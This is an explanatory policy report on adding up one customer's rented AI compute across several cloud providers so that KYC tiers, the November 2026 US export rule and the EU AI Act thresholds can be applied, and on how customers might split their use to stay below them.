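# Counting one customer's AI compute across several cloud providers

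## Why no single cloud provider sees a customer's total

Large AI systems run on specialized chips, tens of thousands at a time for the biggest models, and many of the companies that train or operate these systems rent the chips. Governments and researchers have proposed rules that impose duties on heavy users of this computing power, or compute, and a few have been adopted. A heavy user might have to prove its identity or apply for a license. These rules depend on someone knowing how much compute a customer uses. But a customer can rent from several cloud providers at once, and each provider tracks only the use of its own machines, so someone has to combine their records to find the total.

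### What a provider rents out and what it records

A compute provider is a firm that rents out computing hardware, usually a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure. The chips stay in the provider's data center, and the customer sends in code and data over a network, runs its work there and retrieves the results. Export lawyers call this remote access, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as using the chips in another company's data center, typically by renting capacity there.

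Customers can rent machines on demand, paying by the second or the hour, or reserve them for days or months. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that chips are scarce and that an order worth tens of millions of dollars usually goes through a sales team, so the provider knows about a large customer before any chips start running. Bills for both on-demand and reserved machines are based on chip-hours, the number of chips of a given type multiplied by the hours the customer had them. A customer with 500 chips for 90 days is billed for 1.08 million chip-hours.

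For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) reviewed cloud providers' privacy policies and interviewed several providers. They found that providers routinely keep customer details (name, billing address, payment data and the network addresses used to log in) and the technical data used to calculate the bill. Providers also monitor power draw and network traffic to keep the machines working properly, and some record how heavily each chip is used. They do not normally look at a customer's code or data, and they build their services so that they cannot.

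Some of these records are more reliable than others. A customer can fake much of the identity data, but Heim and colleagues judge the billing data highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. A provider can therefore be more certain of how many hours were used than of who used them.

A provider's records cover only its own hardware. Its best clue about use elsewhere is the traffic in and out of a cluster (a group of linked machines), which providers meter and sometimes bill for. Heavy, regular traffic with outside machines can suggest that those machines are working on the same job, but it doesn't show how many chips they contain or how many hours the chips ran. Heim and colleagues therefore think that detecting a training run spread over several data centers is relatively straightforward when one provider owns them all, and much harder when they belong to different firms. If a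 customer also owns chips, no provider bills it for using them, so even a perfect sum of every provider's records would leave them out.

### Operations, TPP and the checks that depend on them

Rules measure compute in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is the total work in a training run, counted in operations. An operation is one arithmetic calculation by a chip, typically the multiplication or addition of two numbers. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above a threshold of 10^26 operations.

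Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is calculating with. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, added the measure to US export law with its rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The fastest version of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, peaks at about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The score is the same with 8-bit numbers, because they are half as long and the chip runs twice as fast on them. The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their scores.

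TPP measures the capacity a customer holds. A customer with 500 H100s for a week has the same TPP as one with 500 H100s for a year, though the second can do about fifty times as much work. An idle chip also counts at its full TPP.

Most of the duties that thresholds trigger are know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which require a provider to establish who its customer is and what risk it poses. The term comes from banking, and the checks Egan and Heim proposed for compute in 2023 closely follow those banks use. The provider would record the company's name, registration, directors and beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least a quarter of it. It would check these details against government registries, ask what the compute is for, and keep watching for use that does not fit the answer.

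Due diligence tiers are bands of compute use that set how thorough a provider's checks must be, so that a student who rents one chip doesn't need the same checks as a much larger customer. Egan and Heim suggest a light check for everybody and a comprehensive one for customers above the threshold. Because use builds up over time, they also suggest that providers set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. Tiers make sense for a customer with one provider, but when a customer uses several, each provider may choose the wrong tier because it sees only its own part of the customer's use.

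### Three providers, 500 chips each

Suppose a customer rents 500 H100s from each of three unconnected providers, and a rule requires full checks on anyone who holds more than 12 million TPP in total, wherever the chips are. The rule is invented, but the threshold comes from a US export rule of November 2026. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) relays a TechCrunch estimate that 12 million TPP is about 750 H100s. That fits the H100's score of 15,832 TPP per chip, which puts the exact crossing point at the 758th chip.

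| | H100 chips | Aggregate TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 500 | 7,916,000 | 66% |
| Provider B | 500 | 7,916,000 | 66% |
| Provider C | 500 | 7,916,000 | 66% |
| The customer | 1,500 | 23,748,000 | 198% |

Each provider sees about 7.9 million TPP and correctly applies the light check. If it uses warning levels like those of Egan and Heim, the customer triggers the first but not the second. Across all the providers, however, the customer holds almost twice the amount that calls for full checks. No provider could discover this from its own records alone, but any two could by adding their figures together, since two shares already come to 15.8 million TPP.

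Whether a customer counts as large depends on the measure used as well as on the total across providers. If the same customer's 1,500 chips run for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed, the utilization that Heim and colleagues assume for a large training run, they perform about 4 × 10^24 operations. That is one twenty-fifth of the old reporting threshold of 10^26, which the customer would need more than six years to reach at this rate.

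### Developers already rent from many providers

The leading AI developers rely heavily on multiple providers, so the customer in this example should not be seen as suspicious. On April 6, 2026, Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, announced an agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for multiple gigawatts of Google's own AI chips, starting in 2027. Later that month, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's cloud business for up to 5 gigawatts, and said it was already using over one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. In May, Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced another contract. It covers all of the Colossus 1 data center, with more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to the company's statement in Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026).

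Anthropic also buys from Microsoft. The Chinese financial site 东方财富网, in *Anthropic新增微软、谷歌云计算合同承诺逾100亿美元* (2026), cited an Anthropic filing of November 10 showing that the company's commitments had reached $49.2 billion to Microsoft's Azure and $121.6 billion to Google Cloud. OpenAI also divides its purchases among providers. In the autumn of 2025 it announced a commitment to buy $250 billion of Azure services and, within a week, a $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services.

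News reports give totals for the compute Anthropic has arranged to have over the coming years, but readers can learn very little from them about how much it has used. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* adds up the dollars, and the Russian trade site ServerNews, in *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), gives the corresponding capacity as 14.8 gigawatts.

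Two of Anthropic's contracts cost about the same, but only one supplies compute in 2026. Chowdhry (2026), in *Anthropic*, reports from SpaceX's filings that Anthropic is to pay SpaceX nearly $45 billion, at about $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. That capacity began to ramp up in May 2026, and either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice. Anthropic is also to pay the British firm Nscale $45 billion over six years for roughly 460 megawatts of a newer generation of Nvidia chips. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Strikes $45 Billion Deal With Nscale for AI Computing Power* reports that this capacity will start in late 2027.

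There is also no fixed rate for converting dollars into chips. According to the November filing, short-term contracts cost Anthropic considerably more than long-term ones, and Anthropic gained the right to cancel a $34.9 billion lease, though it had no plans to, when Lambda, another cloud company, failed to finish a data center on time. Gigawatts are a slightly better measure because they describe something physical, but they measure electricity, and newer chips perform more operations with the same power. "Up to 5 gigawatts" is also only a maximum.

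For a company of this size, the missing total hardly matters for deciding whether it passes a threshold like the one in the example. If each of the 220,000 chips at Colossus 1 counts as an H100, they alone exceed the 12 million TPP threshold almost 300 times over, and SpaceX can see this without data from Amazon. The total matters for smaller customers, with hundreds or a few thousand chips, because their share at each provider may fall below the threshold even when the sum exceeds it. Most of these customers do not announce their contracts.

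### Ordinary splitting and structuring

Customers use several providers for both commercial and technical reasons. One commercial reason is capacity. Axios reports that before the SpaceX deal, Anthropic had been struggling to meet developers' needs and had imposed aggressive caps on use. A customer short of capacity takes chips wherever it can find them. Others look for lower prices, or want to keep running when one provider has an outage. On the technical side, Metaverse Post's *Anthropic Expands Partnership With Google And Broadcom* (2026) describes how Anthropic trains and runs Claude on three families of chips, from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, so that it can match each job to suitable hardware and make its service more resilient.

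A customer may also split its use to keep each part below a threshold. Bankers call this structuring. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and Egan and Heim recount that some people responded by breaking up their transactions across accounts and days. US law now makes structuring a crime in itself, but only if the person intends to avoid the report. Someone who deposits $6,000 on each of two days because their shop took in that much each day has done nothing wrong.

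Compute has the same problem. The customer in the example may have chosen three providers because none had 1,500 chips free, or to avoid the full checks, and the billing records would look exactly the same. A total would not show the reason either, but in both cases it would put the customer in the tier where somebody asks questions. A total above the threshold should therefore lead to checks, but should not count as evidence of evasion on its own.

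Heim and colleagues think structuring would be hard for the largest training runs. They expect a new generation of models to need about ten times the compute of the last, so if the threshold sits just above current models, a developer would have to spread its run over more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each one. Few providers have enough compute to rent out a share that large. Developers also want their chips in one place with fast connections between them, because splitting a run between distant data centers slows it down.

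This argument holds only if the threshold stays close to the most advanced models and the work is a single huge run. If the threshold were a capacity of 12 million TPP, a customer could rent 1,500 H100s from two providers, 750 from each, and stay below it at both. Much AI work also divides easily. Copies of a finished model can answer users' questions from separate data centers without communicating, and small experiments can be split up the same way. Even a single training run can move from one provider to the next, with each doing part of it, a form of evasion that Heim and colleagues themselves describe.

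### Three ways to get the total

One way to get the total is to have the customer sign an attestation, a statement of its use across all providers. This takes little work because the customer already has all the bills, but a customer that splits its purchases to hide its total has the most reason to leave some out. Another way is central aggregation, in which each provider reports to a regulator or an appointed body that adds up the reports. This depends less on the customer's honesty, but the regulator needs legal authority to collect the data and a way to recognize the same customer in different providers' records, perhaps under different company names. Providers could also exchange data directly. Egan and Heim think this could be a key tool against customers who spread their purchases across providers, but they warn that US antitrust law may restrict it because the providers are competitors.

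## Deciding whether a rule needs a total across providers

Every way of totaling a customer's compute across providers makes work for customers, providers or a regulator, so whoever writes a rule should first check whether the rule needs that total.

One way to check is to imagine a customer slightly above the threshold who moves half its use to a second, unrelated provider. If the duty no longer applies but the danger is the same, counting at each provider separately misses use that the rule was meant to cover. If the danger also goes away, perhaps because it came from having all the chips in one place, separate counts are enough. The result depends on what the rule adds together, which differs between the US export rule of November 2026, an earlier US proposal for cloud companies and the EU's AI Act.

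### What the November 2026 export rule adds together

US export law stops companies in China from buying the most advanced AI chips, but until recently it appeared to let them rent the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore and their neighbors became leading importers of AI chips as data centers there began serving Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 and is open for public comment until January 19, 2027. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop customers from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

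The rule adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. Anyone who ships advanced chips to a data center needs a license if they know that the data center gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Knowing includes being aware that this is highly probable. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The requirement also applies to operators that already have the chips, because BIS treats a change to a restricted use as a new transfer, even if the chips stay in the same building.

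The rule adds up the chips that restricted companies can use at one data center or a group of "linked" ones. It doesn't add up the chips one company can use across all the data centers it rents from. However, a 2025 exception for small chip exports did set its limit per customer, relying on a certificate from the customer.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the rule also does not clearly resolve whether operators must combine the access they give to separate restricted customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track compute for each customer group. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese startups each rent 80 H100s at a data center in Malaysia. Together they have 800 chips and about 12.7 million TPP, enough to require a license, but each startup alone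 has about a tenth of the threshold.

### When two data centers count as one

Many operators run several data centers and could easily get around a count that covered only one building at a time. The definition of linked data centers is meant to prevent this. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that facilities are linked if physical or digital networks let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes separate sites that operate as a single pooled resource.

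Some cases are easy to decide. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, describes a product that links two data centers 83 kilometers apart by optical fiber and offers them to customers as one cluster. If both data centers were outside the United States, their chips would almost certainly count together. Such arrangements will likely become more common. According to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026), Google, Cisco and Marvell are all working on networks to connect distant sites, because a single site may not have the power, cooling or space for the largest clusters.

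Ordinary cloud sites are harder to classify. Cloud companies routinely copy data between sites so that a fire or power cut doesn't destroy it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), linked sites share resources, balance workloads *and* replicate data as a unified whole. Katten's summary uses "or" instead of "and". Two sites that only back up each other's data are separate if "and" is right, but they might be linked if "or" is right, in which case many of a large cloud company's data centers could belong to one group. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also use "and", so Katten's "or" may be a loose paraphrase, but an operator with backup links would be safer checking the regulation's own wording before relying on either.

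Unrelated providers don't normally pool their chips or balance work between them, so their data centers appear to fall outside the definition even when they serve the same customer. The definition might still cover them if the customer runs software that divides one job between clusters at two clouds, because, as the law firms describe it, the definition depends on how the sites work together and doesn't mention who owns them. But neither provider would necessarily know about the other's part, and a provider needs a license only if it knows.

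The table applies section 744.24 to H100s in data centers outside the United States.

| Arrangement | Total TPP held by restricted companies | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| One company, 800 chips at one data center | 12.7 million | Yes |
| One company, 400 chips at each of two linked data centers | 12.7 million | Yes |
| Ten unrelated companies, 80 chips each at one data center | 12.7 million | Unclear |
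| One company, 700 chips at each of three unconnected data centers | 33.2 million | Apparently not |

The company with the most compute is the only one that apparently needs no license.

### How much the export rule misses

An older provision, section 744.23, makes this kind of splitting harder. BIS now reads it as requiring a license when a restricted company is the main remote user of a data center, using more than half of its compute. A company using 700 of the 1,000 chips at a small data center has 70% and falls under this provision. If it uses 700 of 5,000 chips, it has 14% and neither provision applies. Splitting therefore works only at data centers with plenty of other customers. Morrison Foerster considers several of BIS's claims about the legal status of past deployments contestable, so the older provision may be weaker than BIS suggests.

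The new rule also applies to customers who hide behind intermediaries, because it covers access "to or for" restricted companies. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in its own name and 400 more through a reseller at the same data center, all 800 should count, provided the operator knows who the reseller's customer is. A customer from an unrestricted country can also trigger the license requirement if it trains models for a restricted company or supplies models to one. Chip suppliers must obtain information about how a foreign data center checks its customers and who owns or controls them. If the data center refuses or can't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt. These checks concern who the customers are and, in the law firms' accounts, don't extend to what else those customers rent.

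Compute rented inside the United States doesn't count either. National Law Review concludes that the rule as written doesn't cover chips in a US data center, because they have never left the country. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* gives the example of a Chinese firm renting in Virginia, though it expects the government to clarify this.

How much these gaps matter depends on what the rule is for. ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters make up a third of the compute China can use to train the most advanced models, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. A lab that wanted 100,000 H100s without crossing the threshold at any site would need 133 unconnected data centers, and it couldn't easily train one large model across them. If the aim is to slow the training of frontier models, a count by data center is mostly enough. But a company that wants 2,000 H100s to run finished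 models or small experiments could stay under the threshold with only three data centers. To hold every restricted company to 12 million TPP, BIS would need each company's total.

BIS could act against a customer it found spread over many sites. WilmerHale notes that BIS can notify particular companies that they need a license to send specified items to certain persons or destinations. But BIS would have to discover the arrangement first, and it gets few figures to work from under the rule. One reporting duty covers compute used only to recommend products or content. This use needs no license, but the supplier must tell BIS who the customer is and how much TPP it gets.

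Some uncertainties affect the whole rule. Data centers that already provide a "significant volume of compute power" to restricted companies have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a license, but the rule doesn't define the phrase. WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million threshold. It also questions whether BIS has authority for everything in the rule. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS later supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up compute to be key issues in the public comments, so both could still change.

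### The 2024 proposal for US cloud companies

In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule with two duties for American cloud companies. One was to identify foreign customers and verify their identities when they opened an account. This duty had no minimum amount of compute, so no one would have needed to total a customer's compute across providers. A foreign customer with three providers would have gone through the check three times.

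The other duty was to report to the Commerce Department when a foreign customer's purchase could result in training a large AI model capable of helping with malicious cyber activity. The report would have included the estimated number of operations in the training run, the expected dates and the type of chip. The size of the run mattered for this duty, but each provider would have had to report only what it knew. A provider that hosted half a run could have treated it as a smaller run unless it had learned about the other half, and the proposal contained no procedure for combining two providers' figures.

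The technical conditions made this problem worse. BIS left the final conditions to later guidance, but Executive Order 14110, which the reporting duty would have implemented, set interim ones. The run had to exceed 10^26 operations and use a cluster in a single data center with fast internal connections and a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. That is about 101,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers, or half as many with 8-bit numbers. A developer with 45,000 H100s at each of two clouds would have stayed below the required speed at both. Yet if it could keep all 90,000 chips working on the same model at 34% of their 16-bit peak, it would have passed 10^26 operations in about 38 days.

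The comment period ended in April 2024, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the basis for the reporting duty. The identity checks are based on a separate order that Trump signed in January 2021, so BIS could still adopt them without the reports.

### The EU asks the developer

The EU's AI Act avoids the problem by placing the duty on the company that develops the model. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. These duties began to apply in August 2025. (The Act calls the developer a "provider", which has nothing to do with compute providers.)

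The count includes all the compute used to train the model, whether on rented clouds or on the developer's own chips. Under the Act's recitals, the total should also include compute used to improve the model before release, for example by generating synthetic training data or fine-tuning. The developer can calculate this total because it planned the run.

Suppose the customer with 500 H100s at each of three providers uses them all to train one model, at the same 34% of peak speed. The training passes 10^25 operations after about seven and a half months. Each provider has hosted only a third of the work and might not know how large the model is, but the developer still has to notify the Commission. Splitting the training across providers doesn't change that duty, so the EU doesn't need cloud companies to add up their customers' use for this purpose.

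Article 52 does depend on developers reporting their models honestly. If the Commission learns of a model that should have been reported, it can designate that model on its own initiative, but Article 52 doesn't require cloud companies to alert the Commission.

The EU's method also can't replace a customer total in rules about how much compute a customer controls, because it counts operations separately for each model. A developer that trains five separate models with 6 × 10^24 operations each has nothing to notify, even though it has used 3 × 10^25 altogether. The method also doesn't count the operations used to run models after release.

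### Can a high threshold make splitting impractical?

Rule-makers may still be able to set a threshold that is hard to evade if a rule counts each provider separately. Heim and colleagues rely on this when they argue that a customer would need more than ten providers to hide a run ten times the threshold.

If the duty applies above a threshold T and a run needs C operations, the developer needs at least C divided by T providers, rounded up, to keep every share within the threshold. A run of ten times the threshold would fill ten shares exactly, so in practice the developer would need more than ten providers to leave some margin. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 80% of the threshold, and avoiding those too would take even more providers.

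| Size of the run | Providers needed to stay within the threshold | Providers needed to stay below an 80% warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the threshold | 2 | 2 |
| 3 times | 3 | 4 |
| 5 times | 5 | 7 |
| 10 times | 10 | 13 |

If the threshold is 10^26 operations, a run ten times that size, split evenly among ten providers, would need about 38,000 H100s from each for 90 days. Heim and colleagues are surely right that finding ten companies with that much spare capacity would be very difficult.

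Two providers could, however, split a run of 1.5 times the threshold evenly, each supplying about 29,000 H100s for the same 90 days. That's still a huge order, but leading developers already buy from several clouds at this scale. Each provider would see only 75% of the threshold, which is too little to trigger even the 80% warning.

The slow connection between the providers needn't stop the developer either, because the developer could save the model halfway through training and finish at the other provider. Moving the model and setting up the software would take some time, perhaps more if the chips were different, but the delay seems unlikely to deter someone determined to avoid the rule.

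So a high threshold protects against splitting only when the run is many times larger than the threshold. It works well against a developer that skips straight to the next generation, but poorly against one that goes slightly over the threshold. A regulator might accept this if a run of 1.5 times the threshold is only slightly more worrying than one just below it. But if the threshold marks the point where a model becomes dangerous, the regulator needs to know about that run too.

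Which developers can practically split a run also changes as models grow. If the threshold stays the same for several years, the leading developers' runs may reach 20 or 50 times the threshold, making them even less practical to split. Smaller developers would by then be training models at 1.5 or 2 times the threshold, and would need only two providers to split a run. Raising the threshold to keep up with the leaders would free the smaller developers from the duty altogether, but any leader whose new model was only slightly above the new threshold could then split its run.

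### Why low due diligence tiers are exposed

Due diligence tiers have much lower thresholds, so a second provider is much easier to find. Only a handful of companies can rent out 38,000 H100s at short notice, but many more can supply a few hundred. The work is often easier to divide too.

Most of the customers that a low tier is meant to catch also have totals only a few times its threshold. A very large customer would struggle to look small to every provider. Suppose providers apply light checks up to 100 H100s, standard checks from there to 12 million TPP, and full checks above that. The customer with 1,500 H100s would have to split its compute across 15 providers to get light checks from all of them, but only two to avoid full checks. The split across two is harder to notice because the customer doesn't look tiny to either provider.

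Deterrence is also less relevant here, because many customers will end up in the wrong tier unintentionally. A thorough identity check is a small nuisance for an honest company, so it would be unlikely to sign a second cloud contract just to avoid one. A company that wants to hide its owners has a much stronger reason to split its compute across providers.

A regulator that doesn't want to collect totals could lower the threshold at each provider. If a customer has more than 12 million TPP spread over at most three providers, at least one of them must be supplying more than 4 million. Requiring full checks above 4 million at any provider would therefore catch every such customer without the providers exchanging any data. But 4 million TPP is only 253 H100s, so a customer with that many chips at one provider would face full checks even if it had no others. A customer with four providers could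 still avoid full checks by having 3.9 million TPP at each, or 15.6 million in total. Lowering the threshold again to catch that customer would subject even more small customers to them, and at some point finding out the total becomes less burdensome.

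## Recording usage so that separate providers' figures can be added

To calculate a customer's total usage, a regulator has to combine records that several companies keep for their own billing. The figures can be added only if they measure the same thing and describe the same customer, so every record needs a common measure and a common customer identifier.

### Compute accounting

Heim and colleagues use the term compute accounting for estimating how much compute a customer has used on a cluster. The simpler estimate, theoretical compute, needs only billing data and an assumption about utilization:

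*operations = chips × peak speed × seconds rented × assumed utilization*

For 500 H100s running for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 34% of their peak speed, the formula gives 500 × 989.5 × 10^12 × 7,776,000 × 0.34, or about 1.3 × 10^24 operations.

Empirical compute replaces the assumption with readings from the hardware. Chips contain performance counters that track the instructions they execute, though a provider may need a tool from the chip's maker to read them. The provider can also measure how fast data flows in and out of a chip's memory. A provider with no access to the machine's software can still measure power draw and the traffic between machines. Power draw is only a rough guide, because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work.

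Measured figures are more accurate, but every provider can produce theoretical ones. Providers that take readings from individual chips would have to explain in their terms of service how they gather and use them. A customer can also distort some readings by changing how its programs run, though this would probably slow the programs down.

Heim and colleagues see theoretical compute mainly as an upper limit on what a customer could have done. It is an upper limit only if the calculation assumes 100% utilization. If the record assumes 34% and the customer achieves 45%, the customer has done about a third more work than the record shows. A regulator could use the theoretical figure to identify customers near the threshold, then ask only those customers' providers for measured figures.

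Neither estimate requires the provider to know what the customer ran. If a customer performed 4 × 10^24 operations in total across all its chips, no single training run can have used more than that.

Heim and colleagues also want providers to record the rate of use, in operations per second, along with the total. Suppose a developer trains a model on 40,000 H100s at one provider for 45 days, then moves it to 40,000 H100s at another for 45 more. Each provider records about 5.2 × 10^25 operations, roughly half of a 10^26 threshold. But each also records a rate of about 1.35 × 10^19 operations per second, which is fast enough to pass the threshold within 90 days. Either record would therefore be a reason to find out the customer's total across providers.

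### The same use recorded in different ways

Two providers can follow the same formula and still report different figures for the same work, because each chooses the peak speed and utilization it uses. An H100's peak speed depends on whether it works with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, and the bill doesn't show which the customer used. A customer that rents 500 H100s from each of three providers for 90 days could therefore get different figures from them, even if its chips do exactly the same work at all three.

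| | Peak speed used (trillion operations per second) | Utilization assumed | Operations recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 989.5 (16-bit) | 34% | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Provider B | 1,979 (8-bit) | 34% | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| Provider C | 989.5 (16-bit) | 100% | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Sum | | | 7.8 × 10^24 |

If all three had used Provider A's assumptions, the sum would have been 3.9 × 10^24. The customer would then have been below a threshold of 5 × 10^24, instead of well above it as the mixed figures indicate.

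The easiest remedy is for providers to record what they know, which is the chip model, the number of chips, and when the rental began and ended. The regulator can then apply one table of peak speeds and one assumed utilization to every provider. It needs the chip model because chips differ in speed, so chip-hours can't be added across models. An A100, an older Nvidia chip, peaks at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, less than a third of an H100's speed. If a provider has measured the utilization, it can record that separately instead of including it in the total.

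The table of peak speeds must specify which of a chip's advertised peaks to use. Chipmakers advertise a higher peak for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, and a provider that used this figure would double its total for an H100. The table must also specify a number format, which is harder to choose. A customer that actually runs its chips on 8-bit numbers, at the same percentage of peak speed, performs twice as many operations, so Provider B's figure may be right. Multiplying operations by the length of the numbers in bits, as TPP does with speed, would remove the difference. But the thresholds in Executive Order 14110 and the EU's AI Act are set in operations, without adjusting for bit length, so a regulator applying such a threshold would still have to choose a format or ask the customer.

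An example in Heim and colleagues' paper shows how much the unstated assumptions matter. They estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilization, to perform 10^26 operations, but give neither a peak speed nor a number format. At 989 trillion operations per second, the 16-bit peak, the calculation is:

60,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 7,776,000 × 0.34 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26

That is more than 1.5 times the threshold, which about 38,000 chips would have been enough to reach. With 8-bit numbers, the result would be 3.1 × 10^26. For 60,000 chips to total 10^26, either each chip's peak speed would have to be about 630 trillion operations per second or the utilization would have to be about 22%.

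The difference doesn't weaken the paper's argument that very few customers can reach 10^26 operations. It would matter if a regulator used the estimate as a rule of thumb and ignored anybody with fewer than 60,000 H100s, because a customer with 45,000 would pass 10^26 operations in about 76 days.

### Why TPP and operations don't add up

Suppose Provider A records that a customer holds 500 chips with a combined 7,916,000 TPP, and Provider B records that the same customer performed 1.3 × 10^24 operations. These figures can't be meaningfully added, because TPP measures computing capacity and the operation count measures work done. The TPP figure is so small beside the operation count that the sum would still be 1.3 × 10^24, which leaves Provider A's chips out of the total.

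A regulator can convert TPP into operations if it knows how long the customer had the chips and how hard they worked:

*operations = (TPP ÷ bit length) × 10^12 × seconds × utilization*

For 7,916,000 TPP, 16-bit numbers, 90 days and 34% utilization, this gives the same 1.3 × 10^24 operations as before. The conversion is impossible without the rental dates.

Dates also matter when every provider uses TPP. Operations can be added across providers and over time, but TPP can be added only across chips that the customer holds at the same time. If a customer rents 500 H100s from Provider A for the first 45 days and 500 from Provider B for the next 45, it never holds more than 7.9 million TPP. If both providers record only the highest TPP in the period, the sum is 15.8 million, above the 12 million threshold in the November 2026 export rule. With start and end dates, the regulator can calculate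 the customer's total TPP for each day and use the highest.

### Chips that a reseller rents out again

Some companies rent chips from a provider and rent them on to their own customers. Both the provider and the reseller then have a record of the same chips.

Suppose Provider A owns 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to a reseller, which rents 500 of them to a customer and keeps 100 for itself. Provider A may well know who the customer is, so it and the reseller might both report the customer's 500 chips. The customer would then appear to hold 1,000 chips, or 15.8 million TPP, when it actually holds 7.9 million and should be below the threshold.

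The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, has faced the same problem. Large investors often place a trade through one broker while another, the prime broker, looks after their account, and both brokers report the trade. The SEC's *Large Trader Reporting* (2011) explains that brokers must attach a prime-brokerage identifier to these trades so that the agency doesn't count them twice. The SEC's rule on large traders (2012) also requires brokers to mark trades they pass to or receive from another broker.

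Compute records could carry similar marks. Each provider would report only the customers it bills directly, and mark any customer that is itself a provider. The regulator would then count for each company:

*chips counted = chips owned + chips rented from others − chips rented out to named customers*

| | Owned | Rented from others | Rented out | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 1,000 | 0 | 600 | 400 |
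| Reseller | 0 | 600 | 500 | 100 |
| Customer | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Sum | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,000 |

The last column adds up to the 1,000 chips that exist, so the regulator can use the sum to check whether it has removed every duplicate. The regulator's calculation includes each company's total, even the 400 chips that Provider A hasn't rented out. Heim and colleagues similarly argue that a technology company shouldn't escape the rules by calling its use internal. If rental dates differ, the regulator can apply the formula to each day's chips or to chip-hours.

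Without the word "named", a company could shrink its total by claiming to have rented its chips to someone else. If the reseller doesn't identify a customer, the chips should stay in the reseller's own total.

This doesn't fully solve the problem of a foreign reseller that reports nothing. Suppose the customer also rents 300 H100s from Provider B, for a total of 800, or 12.7 million TPP. The records still show only 600 for the reseller and 300 for the customer, both below the threshold. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to BIS (Heim and Egan, 2023), notes that Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require foreign resellers of US cloud services to identify their customers, which could have closed part of this gap.

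The regulator also has to decide where a chain of resale ends. An AI company may rent chips, run its own model on them and sell the model's answers. Its customers don't control the chips, and Heim and colleagues don't count services that only provide access to ready-made models as compute providers. Those chips should therefore stay in the AI company's total.

### Choosing a customer identifier

A company name is a poor identifier because unrelated companies can have similar names, and one group can rent through subsidiaries with completely different names. Providers often have better information. Heim and colleagues found that providers commonly collect details such as tax identifiers, bank details and government identity documents.

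Company registration numbers are easy to use, since nearly every company already has one and a provider can look it up. But a number is unique only within the registry that issued it, so a record has to name the registry too. A group with subsidiaries in Delaware, Ireland and Singapore will also have at least three registration numbers, and nobody can tell from the numbers alone that the subsidiaries belong to the same group.

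The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that financial regulators introduced after the 2008 crisis to recognize the same company in different countries' records. Each subsidiary has its own code, but the public record behind it can name the parent that includes the company in its consolidated accounts, so a regulator could connect many subsidiaries automatically. But a startup that has never traded securities may not have an LEI, and companies can decline to name a parent in some circumstances. An investor with a 30% stake usually doesn't consolidate the company's accounts, so the record wouldn't name that investor as the parent.

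The regulator could instead issue its own number to each customer. It could then decide which companies share a number, and wouldn't have to accept the accounting definition of a group. But it would have to run a registry and persuade customers to register. If several countries did this separately, a multinational customer would have a different number in each, as it does with company registries.

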